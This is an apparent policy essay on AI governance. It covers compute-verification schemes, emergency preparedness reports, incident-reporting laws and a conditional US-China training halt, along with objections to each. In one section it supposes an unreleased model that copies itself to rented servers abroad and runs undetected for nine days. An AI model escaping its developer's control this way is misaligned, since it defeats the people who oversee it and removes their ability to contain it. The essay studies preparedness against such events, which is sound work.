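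*AI 2040* assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, which removes much of the political difficulty. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan wins China's agreement by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspectors can verify compliance with a deal, but the two governments must first agree on its terms. The test-ban negotiators of 1963 faced less of this problem because both sides had just finished large series of tests.

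When Hugging Face announced the breach, MIRI's draft had been public for eight months and Plan A for less than two weeks. None of the measures that governments and companies had adopted by December resembles either.

### Tools for checking compliance

Lawyers can draft a treaty in weeks, but engineers need much longer to build the equipment to verify it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concluded that even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Plan A's verification supplement estimates one to two years, according to Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations working on the technology.

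MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* shows how governments that distrust each other could check each other's AI computing without having to trust each other's chips. Devices on a data centre's network record the traffic between its chips. The operator commits to these records so that any later changes can be detected. Inspectors then examine a random sample of the records, on computers with no outside connection, to see whether they match the work the operator declared.

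Random sampling reduces the number of records inspectors need to examine. If 1 per cent of the records contained evidence of prohibited training, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But inspectors can't sample records from a data centre they don't know about, which is why Plan A and MIRI's draft both begin by locating the chips.

This work could be useful even to people who do not support a halt. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use "Off Switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping dangerous AI development on demand. They want an eventual halt, but argue that the ability to stop should be uncontroversial. Many of the AI employees who signed the July 2026 statement apparently wanted this option.

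### Emergency plans

A government can adopt an emergency plan for responding to an AI incident without changing its position on whether to slow AI. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well the American government could detect and respond to sudden AI threats. It drew on fields such as counter-terrorism, where planners prepare without knowing what form a threat will take.

The 2025 RAND report by Somani and colleagues divides preparation into detection, escalation and containment. It recommends that developers write and rehearse escalation procedures, and that governments consider mandatory reporting. But it found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without one, officials are left to argue during an incident about whether it is an emergency.

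In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published *Preparing for AI security incidents*, and in October RAND added an outline for loss-of-control response plans. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that each covers one kind of threat in depth and leaves out the others, and that governments should instead ask what they would need to be able to do across many different crises. Before Covid-19, for example, influenza topped Britain's list of pandemic risks for years, but the country's preparations did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

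The August 2026 paper defines a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model. It lists 65 capabilities, which its authors planned to rate against 28 scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They had time to rate only 13, mostly by their own judgement, so the results are tentative.

Responses to biological and cyber incidents could draw on existing institutions, but responses to loss of control mostly could not. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 independently had a hypothetical 90 per cent chance of working, all of them would work only about 28 per cent of the time, so a government could be well prepared in most respects and still fail.

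Mengesha and colleagues recommend two first steps that need few resources: choosing the lead agency for each type of crisis in advance, and checking which companies, regulators and allies it could call on. They deliberately leave out triggers for action. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) suggests supplying some through a public registry, where AI companies, cloud providers and agencies would file plans for what they would do if a given event occurred. They could also post bonds, which they would forfeit if the event happened and they failed to act.

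Officials need practice as well as documents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants acted as the committee of senior officials that advises the American president on security. An exercise can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to take charge, though it cannot show how real officials would behave.

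China has a more developed administrative framework. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines cover prevention, early warning, response and recovery, and rely heavily on AI service companies to monitor and act.

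China's regulators can move quickly, as they did in early 2026 when they restricted the AI agent OpenClaw at state-owned companies and government agencies over data security. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the country's preparation for catastrophes as underdeveloped, because existing rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security. The paper recommends requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities and to commit in advance to safety measures at each threshold. Even if China and the United States each had a plan, the two governments would still need to agree on how to contact each other during an incident.

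### One incident under two policies

Suppose an American company discovers that an unreleased model has copied itself to rented servers in two other countries. The copies have been running for nine days and have hurt nobody. The company deletes those it can find but cannot tell whether there are more.

One possible policy is a narrow reporting duty. A developer would have to tell a national agency within 24 hours of learning that a model had operated outside its permitted environment, even if the model was unreleased and had done no harm. The other is a conditional international halt. The United States and China would agree beforehand to stop large training runs for six months if a joint technical panel confirmed that a model had copied itself beyond its developer's control. The table assumes that each policy is already in force and works as intended.

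| Time after discovery | Reporting duty | Conditional halt |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The company informs the agency | The agency informs the other government |
| Day 2 | The agency warns cloud providers, which search for copies | The joint panel begins its investigation |
| Day 10 | Providers delete the copies they have found, while the company continues training | The panel confirms the trigger, and both governments stop large training runs |
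| Day 30 | The agency publishes its first findings | Inspectors check data centres in both countries |
| Month 6 | The company may have a stronger model | The governments end or renew the halt |

A legislature could pass the reporting duty quickly because similar rules already exist. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 24 hours to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days to report serious damage to critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

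None of these rules would clearly cover the hypothetical incident on the first day, when nobody has been hurt and the model is unreleased. An amendment could be short and would cost companies little, and governments accepted a comparable duty five months after Chernobyl. It still might not pass, since even modest AI bills failed in the Senate in 2026.

Reporting helps with loss of control in one way, by giving cloud providers a chance to find copies the company missed. But it does nothing about the nine days before discovery, and it still lets the company train a successor that might hide better. A halt would prevent that training but would not remove copies already running.

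A halt is also much harder to arrange. It has to include both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up within about six months. Voluntary promises by companies are not a reliable substitute. Zhang and colleagues recount that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting without its rivals.

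The trigger has to be something both sides can check. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people who preferred to cooperate still stopped contributing when they did not know the exact threshold for disaster. A panel could establish whether a model had copied itself to a particular server, but it could argue for months about whether a model posed "an unacceptable risk".

Even a clear trigger for a halt creates bad incentives. A company that expects its report to stop its own training may decide not to report. The halt would stop its competitors too, so reporting would put it at less of a disadvantage, but heavy penalties for concealment and independent reports from cloud providers would also be necessary. The country that was behind in AI would gain from a halt, so the other country might suspect it of staging the incident.

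Plan A estimates that verification would take one to two years if preparation began only after the discovery. That would be too late if the warning left 12 months. Governments could stop first and build the verification equipment later, as they tried with nuclear tests in 1958, but that moratorium eventually collapsed.

The reporting duty could come first and supply the facts a halt would depend on. But legislators might pass the easy measure and then lose interest in the harder one, as arguably happened after the 1963 test ban. To reduce that risk, a reporting bill could also fund verification equipment and require the government to open talks on a halt by a fixed date.

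### Objections to preparing for warning shots

If people plan their work around a future incident, politicians can use its absence as a reason to do nothing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei once wrote that much stronger action would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown, so his condition could evidently be met, but others can keep raising the standard of proof. The best reply is to choose preparations that would be worthwhile even if no incident came, such as reporting rules, verification equipment and a channel to Beijing. A communications plan for the first 72 hours would be useful only if an incident happened.

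Advocates can lose credibility if they raise alarms repeatedly. Mengesha notes that false alarms also create pressure to relax the standards that produced them, while missed warnings let harm build up unseen. Advocates should therefore still speak up about small incidents, but they could publish a severity scale in advance, as the nuclear industry has, and say which events would not change their demands. People would have more reason to believe a warning about a serious incident if the advocates giving it had called earlier incidents minor.

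People may also suspect advocates of hoping for harm. Advocates can truthfully say that they want to prevent incidents and are preparing in case they fail. Air-accident investigators prepare for crashes too, but people don't suspect them of wanting one, since they do not usually campaign for a law that a crash would help to pass. Advocates have a motive to exaggerate ambiguous evidence, perhaps without realising it. Their best response is to support fixes that make a dramatic incident less likely, even when those fixes also remove a chance to win an argument, and to put victims' needs ahead of their own demands if an incident happens.

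Laws passed in a crisis can be bad and hard to repeal, even when they were prepared in advance. Many provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act had been ready for years. Congress set sixteen of the act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006, so an expiry date alone is weak protection. Public drafting before a crisis helps only if critics, including civil liberties groups and the companies affected, have time to find the faults.

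The concern applies especially to an international halt. Critics of Plan A compared its chip tracking to a "global panopticon", a charge that *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects. MIRI's draft agreement would go further by restricting research and letting governments track researchers. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, admit that an authoritarian government could misuse such powers, but argue that a private company with a superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. The agreement has no end date, and a country that left it would have to surrender or disable its large AI facilities. These terms make sense if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, but would make the mistake very hard to correct if they are wrong.

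Another objection is that governments should put resilience before restraint. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience as the main policy approach to AI risks. They expect the speed of AI's effects on society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. If so, there may be time to strengthen institutions. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) also argues for putting resilience at the centre of national AI strategy. A country can secure its water systems or stockpile medicines without anyone else's consent, and would benefit even if the next disaster didn't involve AI.

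Scher and colleagues reply that defence cannot always keep up. Attackers may have a lasting advantage with some technologies, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defenders could eventually win, AI may be able to attack critical systems before anyone has secured them all. Resilience also works poorly against a system that can outthink the people maintaining the defences, so whether to prioritise resilience depends partly on how likely such a system is.

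In an AI emergency, officials may refuse to cut power to a data centre or disconnect part of the internet if they fear that hospitals and food supplies would fail. If those services had backup systems, officials could order a shutdown sooner and with less disruption.
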